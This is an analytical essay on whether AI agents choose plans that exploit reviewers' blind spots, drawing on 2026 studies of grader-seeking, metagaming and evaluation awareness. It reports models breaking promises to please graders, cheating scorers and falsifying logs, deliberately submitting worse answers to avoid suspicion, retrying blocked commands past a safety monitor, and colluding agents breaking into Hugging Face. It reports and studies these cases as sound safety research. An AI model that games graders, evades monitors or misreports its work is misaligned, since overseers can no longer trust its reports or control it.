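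Rewarding a planner for results instead of for impressing reviewers weakens its tendency to favour plans whose flaws reviewers miss, but only when those flaws show up in the results. If the hospital based the reward on whether staff could restore the records from the backup, training would discourage plans that leave backups untested. A reward for finishing the move on time would not, and could even favour plans that skip the test.

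A planner with a trained habit should also behave differently from one that predicts its reviewer each time it plans. If the hospital's reviewer starts checking backups after training, a planner acting from habit will keep submitting plans with untested backups, and the reviewer will catch them. A planner that predicts the reviewer's verdicts would notice the change and look for a different flaw.

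## Which kind of selector current AI agents resemble

If the hospital told its planner that a new reviewer always asks about backups, a planner acting from habit would choose the same plan as before, while one that predicts its reviewer's verdicts would probably switch. Looking for that switch is one of four tests that help identify what kind of selector an AI agent is. The others are whether the plans it chooses are bad more often than plans drawn at random from the approved pool, whether that excess grows with the size of the pool, and whether the agent's reasoning mentions whoever judges its work.

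### What each test can show

| Selector | Bad plans, compared with a random draw | Effect of a bigger pool | Effect of news about the reviewer | Mentions of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the reviewer's mistakes | Equally common | None | None | Not expected |
| Shares the reviewer's judgement | Usually rarer, but more common if they look excellent | Larger difference | None | Not expected |
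| Has other goals | More common if those goals conflict with the reviewer's | Larger difference | None | Not expected |
| Models the reviewer and gains from mistakes | More common | Larger difference, often quickly | Chooses differently | Likely, but not certain |

Comparing chosen plans with a random draw shows whether a selector adds risk, but not why. A planner that shares its reviewer's blind spot can produce the same figures as one that exploits it. The comparison also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to check the chosen plans far more thoroughly than the reviewer did. If the hospital knows that 1% of its approved plans are bad, it needs to check about 70 choices to have a good chance of noticing a selector that raises the risk to 6%, and roughly 1,000 to notice a rise to 2%.

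Changing only what the planner believes about the reviewer, while keeping the pool of approved plans fixed, is a better way to find out why it chose a plan. Actually changing the reviewer also changes which plans pass, so the planner could end up with a different plan without adapting to the new reviewer.

Even then, a helpful planner might switch because it takes the reviewer's preferences as a sign of what the hospital wants. The test therefore works best when the reviewer is supposed to prefer something the hospital doesn't.

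### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind run at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The reviewer was a *grader*, an automated process that scores a model's outputs.

They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents written like the news articles and textbooks that models normally learn from. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. They used training rather than the prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might not believe claims in a prompt or might guess that it was being tested.

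In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the task. A version of o3, an older OpenAI model, from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. A version from earlier in training broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The effect of the grader's supposed preference therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

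The late version broke the promise about as often without any invented documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing. So the documents changed its behaviour mainly by making it honest when it believed that honesty would score well.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on. Training made much less difference when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

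A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the same test on two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks. One shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other shifted far less, which fitted Redwood's impression that it had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

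These results are good evidence that training can give a model a motive to please its grader, but much weaker evidence that a model can predict a reviewer's mistakes, because the models learned from the documents what the grader rewards. The o3 versions also hadn't yet had any safety training.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tested versions of o3 on a smaller problem, where the model was given an instruction and a hint that the scoring rewarded something else. The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. In some runs it did so even when told in the prompt that people would read its reasoning whenever it exploited the hint, and it sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff. A selector with a good model of its reviewer would presumably have taken the warning more seriously.

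People discussing that result disagreed about whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and one of them argued that nobody can currently tell. The difference would matter when a planner chooses among approved plans. If the reviewer likes two plans equally, a planner that wants only approval has no preference between them, while one that seeks approval to protect some other goal will choose the plan that better serves that goal.

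### Reasoning about the judge

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so looking for mentions of a judge is the easiest of the four tests. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as described. They found that it became more common during part of o3's training, before any safety training, in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, reasoning about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model hadn't trained on tests of that kind.

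The increase depended on incentives. In one test, reasoning about the evaluation became much more common during training when, according to the prompt, scoring above a certain threshold would block the model's deployment. There was no such increase when, according to the prompt, scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. The model seems to have learned to think about its judge when doing so might help it.

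More reasoning about the judge didn't always lead to more misbehaviour. One test checked whether the model would give a safety board a false copy of answers it had submitted privately. The rate of misbehaviour rose and fell during training but ended close to where it started.

Safety training later reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model in the first test stopped thinking about its judge or just stopped writing about it.

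Models can tailor their actions to a grader without mentioning it in their reasoning. On evaluations designed to bring out this behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

Anthropic has reported the pattern too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning, and found that awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in deployment.

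Digital Applied (2026), a second-hand summary of that document, puts the figure at about 24% during training in coding environments where cheating the grader was a particular risk, and about 3% in deployment. It adds that this awareness affected how the model presented its code, for example by adding caveats, but not the code itself. If so, a reviewer might find the model's bad work easier to approve even though the work was no worse.

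Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, its most capable released model, tends to write shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Anthropic ranks Claude Mythos 5.1 among the models it has tested that can best control what they write in their reasoning. If one of these models never mentions a judge, that is weaker evidence of indifference than it would have been for an older model.

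A model might also write about a grader but act from habit. In a discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that Claude Opus seems to act on an overpowering urge, because it won't change its behaviour even when a goal such as satisfying the user or fooling a judge requires it. Another replies that the experiment with invented documents tested exactly this. The reply is persuasive for late versions of o3, whose behaviour changed with their beliefs, but the experiment didn't include Claude models.

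### Tasks with no honest solution

Agents have gamed their reviewers most openly when they were stuck. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted it:

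| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives roughly the result of trusting an automatic scorer that the cheating had fooled. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours therefore shows how badly false approvals can distort a reviewer's view of a model.

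METR's results don't show that the model *preferred* false approvals. For several of the long tasks, METR had no data left after discarding the cheating attempts, so every recorded attempt was a cheat and even a random draw would have picked one. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

A much larger incident followed in July. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents difficult cybersecurity problems, an estimated 30–40% of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were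 copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about the scorer, not for answers. They could already produce answers of the required form, but they believed the scorer would also read a record of their actions and reject any answer obtained in a forbidden way. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with that record, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

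This is the clearest evidence from 2026 of agents that reason about their judge and act on their conclusions. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. They also showed little interest in hiding their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. They had a motive to exploit the scorer's mistakes but a poor idea of what those mistakes would be.

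Approval-seeking also can't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how to cheat, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and a researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings.

Almost all the agents in the sample had found the others, and such agents were a small minority of all those OpenAI launched, so the 20% isn't a rate for agents in general. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

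### Ordinary work

When a task has an honest solution, agents show much less of this behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for metagaming in OpenAI's recent internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex. They confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of those conversations and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Neither figure includes reasoning that a model didn't write down.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, simulated how Astra would have continued each one, and had an automatic monitor rate the results. The monitor flagged 34 cases (0.063%) of behaviour that a user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none as part of a wider misaligned plan. Anthropic rates the overall alignment risk from its models as low.

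The less serious flags may matter more to someone who reviews plans. The monitor raised them in 13.6% of the tasks for Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They typically concern overstated confidence or exaggerated claims of success. An agent that wrongly claims to have tested a backup gives its reviewer a reason to approve a bad plan, even if it hasn't thought about the reviewer.

Codex also includes something close to a planner and reviewer. A second model, called Auto-review, blocks commands that it judges unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything substantively similar. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by submitting a similar command. In 0.3% of cases it went further and exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review, while Astra neither tried to get round refusals nor exploited such gaps.

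Trying again requires no model of the reviewer, so only the 0.3% looks like a search for the reviewer's weaknesses.

Astra's good results may partly reflect its awareness of being tested. In another test, OpenAI gave models very difficult cybersecurity problems with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. According to OpenAI, most of that reasoning was about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

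Apollo Research also tested Astra before its release and found that it expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions provide little evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The objection is weaker for the simulated staff tasks, where Astra showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had expressed it, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining tasks could still include some where a model was aware but didn't say so.

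The remaining failures often look like excessive eagerness. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to a strong drive to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute partly fit this description. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked systems outside its assigned scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An agent mainly looking for gaps in its oversight would have less reason to respond so strongly to clearer instructions.

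Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach models to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models were harder than expected to train to cheat on these problems. EleutherAI suspects that these models tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to the next. In separate experiments that trained models directly on examples, GPT-OSS models carried cheating over much more readily.

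### Automatic scorers and human reviewers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns automatic scorers. An agent may be graded by the same kind of scorer thousands of times during training, and can sometimes read the scoring code. It has far less chance to learn which flaws a particular hospital reviewer tends to miss.

When agents write about a grader, they don't seem to have a person in mind. Schoen agrees with another commentator that nobody can identify this grader with an actual human who approves or disapproves. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents in the July incident transcripts gave a reason for tampering with their records, the reason was to trick the automatic scorer, not people.

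A few cases come closer to involving a human reviewer. Højmark and colleagues recount one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It could have submitted either version, and it chose by predicting how somebody would judge them, as a selector that models its reviewer does. In another case, which Anthropic lists among Mythos 5's shortcomings, the model tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

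These cases show that current models can take a possible checker into account, but not how often they do. The experiments with human evaluators suggested that a model can mislead people without thinking about them. The difference between scorers and people also matters less where the reviewer is an AI system, as in Auto-review.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures the covariance between an agent's choices and its reviewer's mistakes, because none compares an agent's choice with a random draw from the approved plans for the same task. METR counted cheating in finished attempts, Højmark and colleagues measured which authority a model follows, and the system cards report how often models misbehave. The studies also don't test whether the share of bad choices grows with the number of approved plans.

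Researchers could probably test which kind of selector an agent resembles with the programming tasks that Stroebl and colleagues used. They would ask the agent to pick one of the programs that pass the original tests, without showing it the fuller tests. If 16% of the passing programs are wrong, as in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, about 180 choices would give a good chance of noticing a rise to 24% among the programs the agent picks. Researchers could then offer the agent more programs for each task, or tell it that a stricter reviewer will check its choice.

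### Three kinds of system

Without that measurement, any classification has to rely on how a system works and on the indirect evidence.

A system that samples independent answers until one passes a test is an indifferent selector. We can be very confident of this because it follows from the sampling rule, whatever the model's goals. We should be less confident that a coding agent is indifferent when it sees why its program failed and revises it.

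It is fairly certain that choosing the answer a reward model scores highest is closest to sharing the reviewer's judgement, as long as the reward model learned from people with standards like the reviewer's. Whether this makes bad choices more common is much less certain, because the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' study gave higher scores to agreeing with a user's mistake on some questions and to correcting it on others. A reward model also can't adapt to an individual reviewer unless somebody retrains it or gives it information about that reviewer.

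Agents trained by reinforcement learning can resemble different types of selector in different situations. On automatically scored tasks that they can't complete honestly, some resemble a selector that seeks approval and has an imperfect model of its reviewer. The evidence is fairly strong for versions of o3 before safety training and for the agents in the July incident, but weaker for released models. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated under test conditions, while Astra cheated far less but also showed more awareness of being tested.

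On ordinary tasks, current AI agents more closely resemble a selector whose goals differ somewhat from the reviewer's because it gives too much weight to finishing the job. This conclusion deserves low confidence because it relies largely on OpenAI's own account of its models' failures and on the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete. So far, very little evidence shows that released agents search for plans that a human reviewer will misjudge, but few of the tests would have detected this.

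If the hospital used such an agent today, an untested backup would therefore more likely mean that the agent rushed to finish than that it predicted the reviewer wouldn't ask. That could change if an automatic checker had to approve the plan and the agent couldn't find an honest way to pass.
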